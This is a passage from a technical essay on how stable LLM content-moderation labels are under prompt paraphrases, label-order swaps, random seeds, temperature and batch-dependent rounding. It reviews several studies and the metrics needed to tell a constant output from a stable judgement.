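Hu summarises the test by the direction of error, meaning whether a model's false-alarm rate or its miss rate is higher. The paraphrase left the direction unchanged in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was OLMo-2-7B on XSTest, which switched from a higher miss rate to a higher false-alarm rate. This result is reassuring for Hu's purpose of comparing models, but direction is a coarse measure. Llama-3.1-8B counts as unchanged on XSTest even though its false-alarm rate fell from 0.97 to 0.49.

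Under the paraphrase, the number of flagged benign prompts fell from 97 to 49 out of 100, so at least 48 prompts lost their flag. More labels could have changed, because any prompt that gained a flag must have been offset by another that lost one. Only three benign prompts were unflagged to begin with, so at most three gained a flag and at most 51 lost one. Rewording the instruction therefore changed between 48 and 54 of the 100 labels, or about half.

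Random variation can't account for a change of that size. When Hu repeated the benchmark runs with three seeds, the standard deviation of the error rates never exceeded 0.012.

Most of these flips were corrections. With the paraphrase, Llama-3.1-8B missed only one more harmful prompt, so its accuracy on XSTest rose from 52% to 75%. The new wording moved the margin below zero for about half of the benign prompts and left it above zero for nearly all of the harmful ones. An operator who had tried only one wording would have either rejected the model for flagging nearly everything (the original) or found it a mediocre moderator (the paraphrase).

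The same calculation gives a much wider range for OLMo-2-7B on Ethics, where the miss rate fell from 0.80 to 0.50. At least 30% of the harmful items changed label, but the true figure could be as high as 70%, because the model may have missed all of the 20% it originally caught and caught a different 50%.

The possible range of label changes is even wider where the rates barely moved. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 21 benign XSTest prompts under the original wording and 24 under the paraphrase. The number of changed labels could be as low as 3, if the 24 include all of the original 21, or as high as 45, if the two groups share no prompts. So the table is good evidence that Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B are sensitive to this paraphrase, but much weaker evidence that Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B are steady. Hu has released item-by-item verdicts for the main benchmark, and equivalent files for the two extra prompts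 would show how many labels changed.

The label-order swap had about three times the effect of the paraphrase. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the swap moved the false-alarm rate by 28 percentage points and the miss rate by 19, while the paraphrase moved them by 9 and 6. The swap also reversed the direction of error in four combinations, two for Gemma-2-9B and two for OLMo-2-7B. Hu attributes this to a bias towards one answer position.

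When "flag" was no longer option A, Gemma-2-9B flagged less on all three benchmarks, which a fixed bias towards one letter would explain. But the same swap made OLMo-2-7B flag far more on Ethics and WildGuard and less on XSTest, so the effect of the letters seems to depend on the content as well.

The test used only one paraphrase, and another might have moved Llama-3.1-8B the other way. All four models were also old and small by the time Hu published. The large shift for OLMo-2-7B came on Ethics, where "harmful" means that somebody did something immoral. A content policy gives little guidance on that, so the wording may matter more there than it would for threats or slurs.

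### Whether scoring could explain the flips

If Hua and colleagues' argument about rigid scoring applied to moderation labels, the flips above would be a fault of the measurement.

The argument is weaker for a closed label set, because it depends on a rigid scorer rejecting correct answers that a more lenient reader could recover. Hu's parser could read almost every output in the main benchmark, and Palla and colleagues made answers outside the label set impossible, so a lenient reader would have very few answers to recover.

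Making a model answer with a letter, or selecting its answer from a set of permitted tokens, may produce less consistent labels than letting it answer in free text. The large effect of Hu's label-order swap suggests this, since the letters carry no information about the policy. If the flips disappear when the tester runs the same paraphrases in a second answer format, the first format caused them and the operator should change it.

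Even then, the original flips were real for anyone who used the original format. A platform removes or keeps a post according to the label its software reads, so it would not help a user whose post was removed that the model's answers would have been more consistent in prose. Scoring artefacts matter when measuring how well a model understands a policy, but the format is part of the system being tested when measuring whether moderation treats posts consistently.

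### Studies that found steady labels

Two studies from 2026 report much more consistency. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* uses posts from Bluesky, a social network whose public data include its own moderation decisions. The researchers gave each model four versions of Bluesky's policy. The shortest had 242 words and contained only label descriptions. The others added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules and exceptions, or both, and the longest had 3,014 words. At temperature 0, Gemma 4 31B made the same flag decision with all four versions for 95% of a random sample of posts, and Qwen3.5 27B did so for 96%.

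These figures overstate how stable the labels are, because they come from ordinary traffic, where most posts would not be flagged under any version of the policy. Human annotators judged only 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, and a model that never flagged anything would score 100% for consistency. Based on the precision and recall in the study, both models flagged about 4% of these posts under the full policy. Gemma 4 changed its decision on 5% of the posts, which is more than it flagged under the full policy, so about half or more of the posts it flagged at any level did not stay flagged at every level.

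The four versions also differ in meaning. The short version tells the model to label crude language as rude, while the detailed rules exempt crude language that expresses exasperation and attacks nobody. A post that swears about a delayed train should therefore be flagged under the short version but not under the detailed rules. Adding the details roughly halved the flagging rates and brought the decisions closer to those of the annotators. Some of the 5% therefore come from a model following its instructions, and the study offers no way to separate these cases from arbitrary changes.

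The researchers also had the models sort posts that Bluesky had already moderated into categories such as porn, sexual, rude and threat. As the policy grew, most category labels stayed the same. Those that changed tended to move to a neighbouring category, for example from one kind of adult content to another. The "rude" and "sexual" labels were the least stable. These changes don't matter on a platform that removes everything it flags, but they affect what happens to a post if the platform puts a warning on one category and deletes another.

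The second study is closer to a paraphrase test, but its task is less like moderation. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked six open models whether a facilitator should step into an online or spoken discussion, either to encourage good behaviour or to discourage bad behaviour. A facilitator tries to improve a conversation, so the models were not deciding whether anyone had broken a rule. A separate language model wrote five variants of the instruction, and the researchers checked them. One was concise, one was descriptive, one was framed as role-play, and two warned the model against intervening too often.

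Agreement between pairs of variants ranged from 0.42 to 0.98. Tsirmpas and colleagues call the judgements broadly consistent, with Qwen2.5 7B as a possible exception. To control for random variation, they ran the original instruction five times. Every model gave identical answers each time, so the disagreements must come from the prompts.

"Broadly consistent" is a generous description, though. The highest scores come mainly from comparing the two cautious variants with each other, where agreement averaged 0.96 across the six models. Agreement averaged 0.76 among the concise, descriptive and role-play variants, which carry no added warning. If the scores are simply the share of matching answers, about a quarter of the judgements changed from one wording to another, which would be hard to defend in a moderation system.

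Explicit warnings to intervene less changed the models' answers no more than a new style did. Agreement between a cautious variant and one of the other three averaged 0.78, about the same as among those three. This suggests that the models reacted about as strongly to the prompt's style as to its content. But agreement scores don't show which way the answers moved, and the warnings may have had a consistent effect that the styles did not have.

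### Model size, task and sample

These results conflict less than they appear to. About 5% of decisions changed on ordinary posts, about a quarter on facilitation, and at least 7% overall on Hu's balanced benchmarks, where the rate ranged from under 2% for Qwen2.5-7B to at least 14% for Llama-3.1-8B. The studies used different models, tasks, posts and prompts, so the variation in these rates cannot be attributed to any one of those differences alone. However, there is some evidence about the effect of each.

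Larger models seem less sensitive to wording. Palla and colleagues repeated their test with models of several sizes from different providers, and sensitivity to the style of the prompt fell as size increased. This is the best evidence on the question because the requests and wordings stayed the same. In the facilitation study, agreement was also higher for the larger model in each family. Averaged over all ten pairs of variants, it was 0.86 for Llama 70B and 0.79 for Llama 8B, 0.82 and 0.79 for the two OLMo models, and 0.77 and 0.71 for the two Qwen models.

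Larger models are not always more consistent, though. Qwen 32B gave the same label across wordings less often than Llama 8B did, so the model family matters at least as much as the number of parameters. Even with the most capable models that Palla and colleagues tried, two prompt styles with nearly the same average accuracy differed by about five points on hate, so at least one in twenty hateful requests was labeled correctly under one style and incorrectly under the other. Part of that gap may again come from a difference in policy, since the annotator-friendly style, which did better, refers to "encouraging" hatred where the original refers to inciting it.

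There is little direct evidence from moderation for today's leading commercial models. Mamaev and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 5, but hate speech was only one of the concepts they studied. Romanou and colleagues paraphrased questions with one correct answer. They found a large gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which is a reason to test the particular model rather than assume that models of the same generation behave alike.

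The task affects how many cases lie near the boundary. It is usually clear whether a comment threatens violence, but not whether a discussion would benefit from a kind word from the facilitator. Tsirmpas and colleagues found that even trained people intervened at quite different rates. A larger share of borderline cases would explain why labels change so much more for facilitation than for the Bluesky posts, even among models of about 30 billion parameters. This explanation is a guess, because the facilitation models were also from an older generation and compressed to four bits per parameter.

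The choice of posts probably accounts for most of the remaining difference. XSTest uses prompts that look dangerous but aren't, so it is very different from a random sample of Bluesky posts. The 95% is roughly how often a decision on ordinary traffic survives a change in the policy text, while Hu's 48 of 100 shows what one rewording can do to harmless posts that sound dangerous. The second figure matters more to users who write about killing a computer process or surviving abuse.

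An inexpensive experiment could distinguish between these explanations by running one set of checked paraphrases on both random and borderline posts, with a small and a large model from the same family. None of these studies did that.

### Steering with definitions

Operators also reword prompts on purpose to change a model's decisions. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this with slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed as expressions of pride or friendship. Each of its 300 posts contains one of three slurs and was judged by at least five annotators from the relevant community. One prompt gave the models only the task. The steered prompt added definitions, including one that described reclaimed use as an expression of "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity".

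When operators reword the instruction, they want labels to change, but only from wrong to right. Because there are only two labels, every change either corrects an error or introduces one, and Chance and Chang counted both. With Gemma 2 9B, corrections outnumbered new errors for all three slurs. Llama 3.1 8B and WildChat, a model built on an earlier Llama, changed their labels about as often as the other models, but generally for the worse. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed and false detections of reclaimed use, rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems, including GPT-4o, and fell for Llama 3.1 8B and WildChat.

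A paraphrase test can find a fault without reference labels, since any change counts against the model, but a steering test needs them to check whether the changes are correct. A model whose labels never changed would pass the paraphrase test perfectly, but an operator could not correct it by rewriting the definition. An operator therefore wants labels to change little under a paraphrase and to change more, and mostly correctly, under a new definition.

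Two models appear in both Hu's test and this one. Gemma 2 9B's error rates hardly changed under Hu's paraphrase, and adding the definitions improved its labels. Llama 3.1 8B's error rates changed a great deal under the paraphrase, and adding the definitions introduced more errors than it corrected. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks are so different, and Gemma 2 9B can't be called robust given how swapping the letters affected it. But the pattern is what one would expect if Llama 3.1 8B responds to the presence of new text as much as to its meaning.

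Better scores after steering can also be misleading. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, returns the probability that a post violates a written policy. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, the average probability fell for both reclaimed uses (by 0.13) and derogatory ones (by 0.06). The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests some effect in the intended direction, but Chance and Chang found that the model separated the two kinds no better than before. Most of the gain came because the model had been flagging too many posts and now flagged fewer overall, which also increases the risk of missing real abuse. An operator could have achieved much the same result by raising the threshold for flagging a post.

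The models' explanations changed more than their decisions. After steering, the explanations used words from the definitions whichever label the model gave. "Reclamatory", which occurs only in the steered prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Finding a policy's new wording in a model's explanation is therefore no evidence that the wording decided the label, so testers have to check the labels themselves.

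Some moderation models apply built-in categories, so rewording the policy does not change their labels. Chance and Chang could not steer two such models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, with instructions about reclaimed language. An operator therefore can't reword the policy to correct their mistakes, such as WildGuard's flagging of every reclaimed use in the set as harmful.

Newer guard models are more open to custom policies. When the Bluesky researchers replaced Llama Guard 4's built-in categories with Bluesky's policy, the share of posts from verified organisations that it flagged fell from 15.3% to 4.5%. The annotators considered none of those organisations' posts unsafe. Llama Guard 4 still did worse than the general-purpose model Meta built it from. If a guard model accepts a written policy, its operator has to test the policy's wording, as with any other prompt.

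## Repeating one prompt with different random seeds

Some posts change label when the same prompt is run with a different random seed. Every paraphrase test needs to account for this background rate, because label changes between two wordings are evidence of an effect of wording only if they happen more often than changes between seeds. The rate also matters to operators, because it is roughly the share of decisions that would have gone the other way if the post had arrived a minute later.

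### The procedure

The tester changes only the seed and keeps the wording, answer format and model version fixed. The hardware, numerical precision (how many digits the computer keeps of each number) and batch size (how many requests the server processes together) also have to stay the same, because each can shift the scores slightly. Two easily overlooked settings, top-p and top-k, make the software discard unlikely tokens before it draws one. If a post has a 0.95 chance of a flag and top-p is 0.9, the software discards "do not flag" before the draw, so the post gets the same label with every seed.

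The tester first runs every post several times under greedy decoding, where the seed should have no effect, so any change in the label must come from the computation. The tester then runs every post repeatedly at the temperature the platform uses, with a new seed each time, which adds the variation from random sampling. A greedy test alone would make many systems look more stable than they are, because an operator who never set the temperature may well be sampling at 1.

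Labels are more likely to disagree when a prompt is run more times. At T = 1, the borderline post with a margin of 0.4 gets different labels in two runs 48% of the time, but five runs produce at least one disagreement 91% of the time. For the clear post with a margin of 4, the figures are 3.5% and 8.7%. A flip rate over five seeds is therefore not directly comparable to a disagreement rate between two runs.

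If the software restarts the series of random draws for every request, and every request in a run has the seed 42, then every post gets the same draw. A low draw pushes all the borderline posts towards "flag", and five seeds give only five draws for the whole test set. The tester can avoid this by giving each post its own seed in each run, for example by combining the post's number with the run's number.

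Providers offer limited control over this variation. Microsoft, like OpenAI and Google, describes reproducible output as a best effort and does not guarantee identical answers. According to Microsoft's documentation, a higher limit on output length generally makes answers less repeatable, even with a fixed seed. OpenAI warns on its reference page for the Chat Completions interface that support for settings differs by model. On OpenAI's developer forum, the user who started the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that the newer Responses interface has no seed setting and that the one in Chat Completions is deprecated. This is the user's reading of the documentation, not an announcement by OpenAI.

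If there is no seed setting, the tester can send the same request several times. This measures the same variation as changing the seed, although nobody can replay a particular run. Having no control over the temperature is a bigger problem, because the tester then can't run the greedy-decoding part of the test or tell whether labels changed because of random sampling or numerical differences.

### Why greedy runs can still differ

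Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so five seeds should give five identical labels. When they don't, the scores themselves have changed.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the last digits of a language model's scores, because the computer rounds each result. Suppose a computer kept only three digits of every number. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model adds so many numbers that rounding can still affect its scores.

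The order in which the chip adds numbers depends on how busy the server is, because server load changes the batch size, and the chip splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes (*LLM-42*, 2026).

A server that receives exactly the same requests in the same batches returns the same answers, but a user can't control what other people send at the same moment. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that language models' answers vary because the parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time.

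A tester who runs the same file of posts in the same order on an otherwise idle machine will probably get the same labels every time, but the labels may still flip once the system goes live. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured both situations with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Running each text alone twice never changed the top token, but running it in a batch of 32 changed it at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions overall. This is what one would expect if rounding can only reverse near ties.

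The effect of batching depends heavily on numerical precision. In a separate comparison of three number formats over the same number of positions, batching changed the top token 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in float16 and never in float32. Float32 stores each number in 32 bits, while the other two use 16. Bfloat16 is the least precise of the three and a common choice for running language models. In bfloat16, 99.9% of the shifts in the gap between the two leading scores were no larger than 0.375. If a moderation model behaved the same way, the label of a post with a gap of 0.3 could occasionally flip under greedy decoding, while that of a post with a gap of 4 would not.

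They also found that the effect can disappear by chance at some text lengths. With batches of 32 in bfloat16, the gap moved at about 55% of positions when the texts were 288 tokens long, but at none when they were 320, 384 or 512 tokens long, because the chip's software added in the same order at those lengths. A tester whose prompts all had such lengths would wrongly conclude that the system is repeatable, and adding one sentence to the policy could bring the variation back. The test should therefore use posts of realistic and varied length. After a run with fixed batches, a second greedy run with the posts shuffled and the batch size changed shows how live traffic might affect the results.

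### Long answers and expert routing

A label that follows a chain of reasoning has hundreds of chances to flip, rather than the single chance it has when it comes first, because any changed token can alter the rest of the text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite earlier measurements on larger models in which batching changed 0.3 to 1.3% of tokens. At 0.3%, a 300-token chain has a 59% chance (1 − 0.997^300) of containing at least one changed token, if the changes are independent. Many such changes may only swap one word for another with a similar meaning, so the label would flip much less often than the text changes.

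Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on final answers, though in mathematics and programming rather than moderation. They ran four models under greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of 0.94 percentage points in bfloat16 and 0.13 in float32. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length, the standard deviation on the AIME 2024 competition was 9.15 points in bfloat16 and zero in float32. The bfloat16 figure is partly due to the small size of the test, which has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Reasoning models also varied more in most of the other comparisons.

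One of their examples shows how a flip happens. In one set-up, the model gave "know" a 49.75% chance of being the next word and "have" a 43.91% chance. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two words' scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, fell from 0.125 to almost zero, and the two answers diverged from that word on.

Thinking Machines sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the standard code with batch-invariant code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all the answers were identical. Even with the standard code, a one-token label would have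 been the same every time, but this was one easy question whose answer had an unusually predictable opening.

Near ties can also matter in the routing step of mixture-of-experts models, a design many large models use. A small component scores sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If rounding reverses a near tie between two experts, the token passes through different weights, which could move the margin by far more than the rounding error itself. How often this changes a moderation label is unclear. The Qwen3 model that Thinking Machines used is a mixture of experts, and fixing the order of addition was enough to make its answers identical, so routing added no randomness of its own in that test.

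### Steady error rates and steady labels

The direct evidence suggests that moderation labels vary little between seeds under greedy decoding. Hu ran 25 combinations of model and benchmark with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the false-alarm and miss rates was at most 0.012, and the median was 0.000. Each benchmark has about 100 benign and 100 harmful items, so one changed label moves a rate by about 0.01. The largest deviation therefore corresponds to a difference of two or three labels between runs, and the median to no change in the number of errors. Hu concludes that the greedy decisions are effectively deterministic.

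Error rates alone can't prove that labels stay the same across seeds, because opposite changes can cancel out. If 10 benign posts gained a flag and 10 other benign posts lost one, the false-alarm rate would stay the same although 20 labels had changed.

Such a coincidence is unlikely if each post's label varies independently. If post i has a chance pᵢ of being flagged, the number of flags varies between runs with a variance of Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the expected number of labels that differ between two runs is twice that, Σ 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A standard deviation of 1.2 flags per 100 posts means a variance of 1.44, so about three labels per 100 would differ between two runs. For 20 labels per 100 to differ on average, the variance would have to be 10, which means a standard deviation of about 3.2 flags, far more than Hu observed.

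Hu's labels were therefore probably almost as steady as the rates. Some doubt remains because three runs give a poor estimate of a variance, and because rounding differences within a batch may not be independent from post to post. If the three runs also used identical batches, they would understate the variation under live traffic. The argument doesn't apply to rewordings, because a new wording can systematically raise some margins and lower others. A tester who has the individual labels can skip the algebra and compare them post by post.

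Hu's result covers greedy decoding with a short answer. It gives no information about the same models at T = 1.

### Frontier models on difficult items

*Jagged Judges* covers much larger models and finds more variation. Its nine judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on average across three tests that gave them no new information. Only one of these tests repeats an identical prompt, so the average does not isolate the effect of the seed. The appendix reports each test separately, and the table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

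| Model | Identical prompt repeated | New random string each time | Two arguments in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Grok-4.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.7 | 11.8 | 5.4 |

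Averaged over the nine models, repeating an identical prompt changed 4.9% of verdicts, and adding a meaningless string changed 6.8%. Most of the string's apparent effect is therefore ordinary variation between runs. The string more than doubled the rate of changed verdicts for Claude 4.6 Sonnet but made almost no difference for Grok-4.1 Reasoning. Without the plain repeats for comparison, Grok-4.1 Reasoning would have ranked as the model most sensitive to stray text.

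These percentages are the share of repeats whose verdict differed from the model's first verdict. The share of items whose verdict ever changed must be at least as high. For example, if 5% of repeats differ and each item has ten repeats, between 5% and 50% of items changed at least once.

The rate rises from 3.1% for Grok-4.1 without reasoning to 11.7% with it, which fits the idea that reasoning adds variation. But temperature could explain part of the difference. The researchers set it to 0 only for models that accept the setting and left the others at their default, so some of these verdicts may have been sampled randomly.

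Several features of the design probably raise the rates above what a platform would see. The researchers chose most of the items because they were hard to judge, and they included tasks unrelated to moderation, such as deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They also used GPT-5 to extract the verdicts from free-form answers, so a few of the changes may be extraction errors. On the other hand, half of the tasks used a five-point scale, on which only a move of two or more points counted as a change. The table is good evidence that leading models sometimes give different verdicts on the same difficult item, but it is weak evidence about how often they do so on ordinary posts.

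### Refusals at four temperatures

The evidence on how the effect of the seed grows with temperature comes from a different task, refusing harmful requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds at each temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The flip rate is the percentage of requests for which the five labels were not all the same.

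| Model | Flip rate at T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | Average share of the five labels matching the commonest one, T = 0 | Same, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 98.6 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 98.5 | 92.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 96.7 | 94.5 |

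Raising the temperature from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1 multiplied the flip rate by more than four for Llama 3.1 8B but only by about 1.5 for Qwen 3 8B, so the flip rate under greedy decoding does not reliably predict the rate at another temperature. Between 41% and 88% of the increase, depending on the model, had occurred by T = 0.3, so a low temperature is not a close substitute for greedy decoding.

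Moderation labels should vary less than the responses Larsen tested. Those responses ran up to 512 tokens, and a single early token can turn a refusal into a partial answer. A moderation model that gives its label first generates no earlier text that could change the label. Larsen also used three categories, and some flips were only between full refusal and partial compliance. Over all 20 runs of each request, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three categories, 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

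#### When the judge is noisy

Some of the flips came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Larsen left it at its default temperature of 1, so it could give the same reply different labels. To check, Larsen looked at the requests for which a model wrote identical replies under all five seeds at temperature 0. The judge gave those replies mixed labels on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

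Those nine are certainly judge errors, so judge errors account for at least nine of the 81 greedy flips recorded for Qwen 2.5. The true number could be much higher. If the judge were equally erratic on all 876 requests, it would have produced about 51 of the 81 flips. This extrapolation is rough because requests that always get the same reply may be easier or harder to judge than the rest. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 gives only one or two flips out of about 45, so its greedy flips seem mostly real.

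Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the replies of these two models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. When Larsen kept only the replies on which they agreed, the overall flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This step removes some judge errors but also some genuinely borderline replies, so the difference does not measure judge noise.

A moderation test avoids this problem if it extracts the label with a fixed rule. If a second model interprets free-text answers, the problem remains, and the operator should use greedy decoding for that model and have it read a sample of identical answers more than once.

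#### How far to trust a single run

Larsen also calculated how often the label from one run matches the majority label from all five. For Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the two matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. The majority label from three runs matched the five-run majority 99.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 94.8% at 1.

The last two columns of the table extend this result to the other models. The average share in those columns is the probability that a run picked at random from the five matches the most common label. With Claude as the judge, a single run at T = 1 therefore matched the most common label between 92.6% and 96.4% of the time, depending on the model.

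All these figures are somewhat too high because each run is compared with a majority that it helped form. If a request has two equally likely labels, an average of 3.44 out of five runs share the majority label, so a run from that set agrees with the majority 69% of the time. A sixth run would agree only 50% of the time. Larsen's figure of 100% for five runs is meaningless because it compares the five runs with themselves. The study shows that one run is usually enough under greedy decoding and often isn't at T = 1, but it can't show that five are enough. Testing that would require comparing the majority of five runs with a separate, larger set of runs.

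### Drawing labels from stored scores

Running the model again for every seed is wasteful if the label is a single token. The seed affects only the random draw of the label from the model's scores, and those scores are the same on every run, apart from rounding. For the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions* at Delft University of Technology, Santos (2026) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer "1" for hate speech or "0" for anything else on the 3,728 test cases in HateCheck, a dataset for testing hate-speech detectors. Santos ran the model once on each case, converted the scores of the two answers into probabilities, and drew 50 labels per case, which takes almost no computing.

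The tester can calculate the expected disagreement exactly without drawing any labels. Two draws on a post disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the expected disagreement is the average of that probability over all posts. For a set made up of the borderline post and the clear one, it is (48% + 3.5%) / 2, or about 26%. The tester can also divide the stored margins by a different temperature and repeat the calculation, so one run is enough to compare ten temperatures.

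Santos found that adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt did not make labels more repeatable. At T = 1, two draws from the same prompt agreed on 95.8% of cases with no definition, 95.2% with Reddit's rule against hate, and 93.4% with two articles of Bulgarian law.

One explanation is that the definitions made more cases borderline. The first Bulgarian article covers hatred based on race, nationality or ethnic origin, while HateCheck also contains attacks on women and disabled people. A model that would otherwise label an insult to women as hateful may be less certain when given a law that doesn't mention women. Santos similarly suggests that the legal definition conflicts with the model's own idea of hate speech.

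This effect is small and comes from one older model with three prompts. The thesis's figures also seem inconsistent. It reports an average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of about 0.59 alongside these results, where 0.69 would mean a coin flip on every case. Entropy that high would lower agreement between draws to about 60%. The two sets of numbers probably come from different temperature settings, so the agreement figures need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

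The thesis also reports temperatures that a reader could easily misuse. Santos found that the model's probabilities were overconfident and calculated that the best temperatures for correcting them were 3.1 with no definition, 4.3 with the Bulgarian law and 5.0 with Reddit's rule. Hu did the same for six models and got values from 2.7 to 9.0. These fitted temperatures are meant to turn a score into an accurate estimate of how likely the label is to be right. They don't change the greedy label, because dividing a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

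Sampling at that temperature would be a mistake. At T = 4, the clear post with a margin of 4 has only a 0.73 chance of being flagged, and two runs would disagree on it 39% of the time, compared with 3.5% at T = 1. An operator can instead apply the fitted temperature to the stored scores to judge confidence, and still choose the label greedily.

The shortcut also depends on storing the right scores. When Santos first sent the test cases one at a time, one of the two answers had a score of minus infinity in 94.2% of cases, and repeated runs that should have been greedy agreed only 98.2% of the time. Both problems disappeared when Santos switched to batches of 32. Santos credits the batching, but that is an unlikely cause because batching changes scores only slightly. A filter such as top-p, which sets the scores of discarded tokens to minus infinity, would better explain the missing scores,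 and sampling left on by accident would explain the changed labels. Whatever the cause, a tester should check that both labels have finite scores before using them.

If a model reasons before it answers, its stored scores apply only to the chain of reasoning that preceded them, so the tester has to rerun the model for each seed. Stored scores also omit rounding differences between batches. A tester who relies on stored scores should still run some posts through the live system several times, especially those with margins near zero.

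## Telling a constant output from a stable judgement

If a post's label stays the same across every seed and prompt wording, the model may be applying the policy consistently, or it may be giving every post the same label. Flip tests can't distinguish these cases because they compare a model's labels only with each other.

### Three models and 200 posts

Three hypothetical models each label 100 harmful and 100 benign posts twice, using the same prompt and two seeds. Model A flags every post. Model B flags each post with a probability of one half, regardless of its content. Model C flags 88 of the harmful posts and 18 of the benign ones, and changes its label on six posts between runs.

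| Model | Output | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Youden's J | Labels that differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Constant | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| B | Unstable | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 0 | about 50% |
| C | Stable judgement | 85% | 18% | 12% | 0.70 | 3% |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish A from B. A ranks first on flip rate, ahead of C, even though C is the only one of the three worth using. The overall flag rate doesn't distinguish B from C either, since B flags about 100 of the 200 posts and C flags 106.

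Youden's J is 1 minus the false-alarm rate minus the miss rate. It is zero whenever a model flags harmful and benign posts equally often, whether it flags all of them, half or none. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J and balanced accuracy for choosing which language models to use as judges. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so both give the same ranking. J separates C from A and B, and the flip rate then separates A from B. A test needs both J and the flip rate. Cohen's kappa can't replace them because it is undefined when both runs give every post the same single label.

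A constant output looks much better when most posts share its label. On a platform where 2% of posts are harmful, a model that never flags anything is 98% accurate. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.82 for GPT-4.1 on comments by software engineers, although the model caught only 20% of the toxic comments and cleared 97% of the others. These figures imply that about a fifth of the comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "not toxic" would have been about 80% accurate. GPT-4.1's J was only 0.17.

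F1 has the opposite weakness, since a model that flags everything scores well when most of the posts are harmful. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, four current models had an F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. The annotators judged 83.7% of those posts unsafe, so flagging every one would have given an F1 of 0.91. The models did much better than a constant on unmoderated posts that resembled the moderated ones. Only 34.6% of these unmoderated posts were unsafe, so flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.51, while Gemma 4 reached 0.81. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) similarly warns that if a test of building-damage assessment contains many severe cases, a model can score higher on accuracy and F1 merely by reporting severe damage more readily.

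### One model that flags nearly everything and one that misses most harm

Llama-3.1-8B came close to flagging everything in Hu's benchmark. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, its false-alarm rate was 0.85 and its miss rate 0.08. On the Ethics items, it flagged every action, harmful or benign. This result would score very well on a test of repeatability, since the error rates barely changed between seeds in any of the combinations Hu repeated.

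OLMo-2-7B had a weaker bias in the opposite direction, toward not flagging items, with an average false-alarm rate of 0.10 and a miss rate of 0.54. The table gives the share of benign and harmful items that each model flagged. The closer the two shares, the less the label depends on whether the item is harmful.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B: benign flagged | Harmful flagged | OLMo-2-7B: benign flagged | Harmful flagged |
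|---|---|---|---|---|
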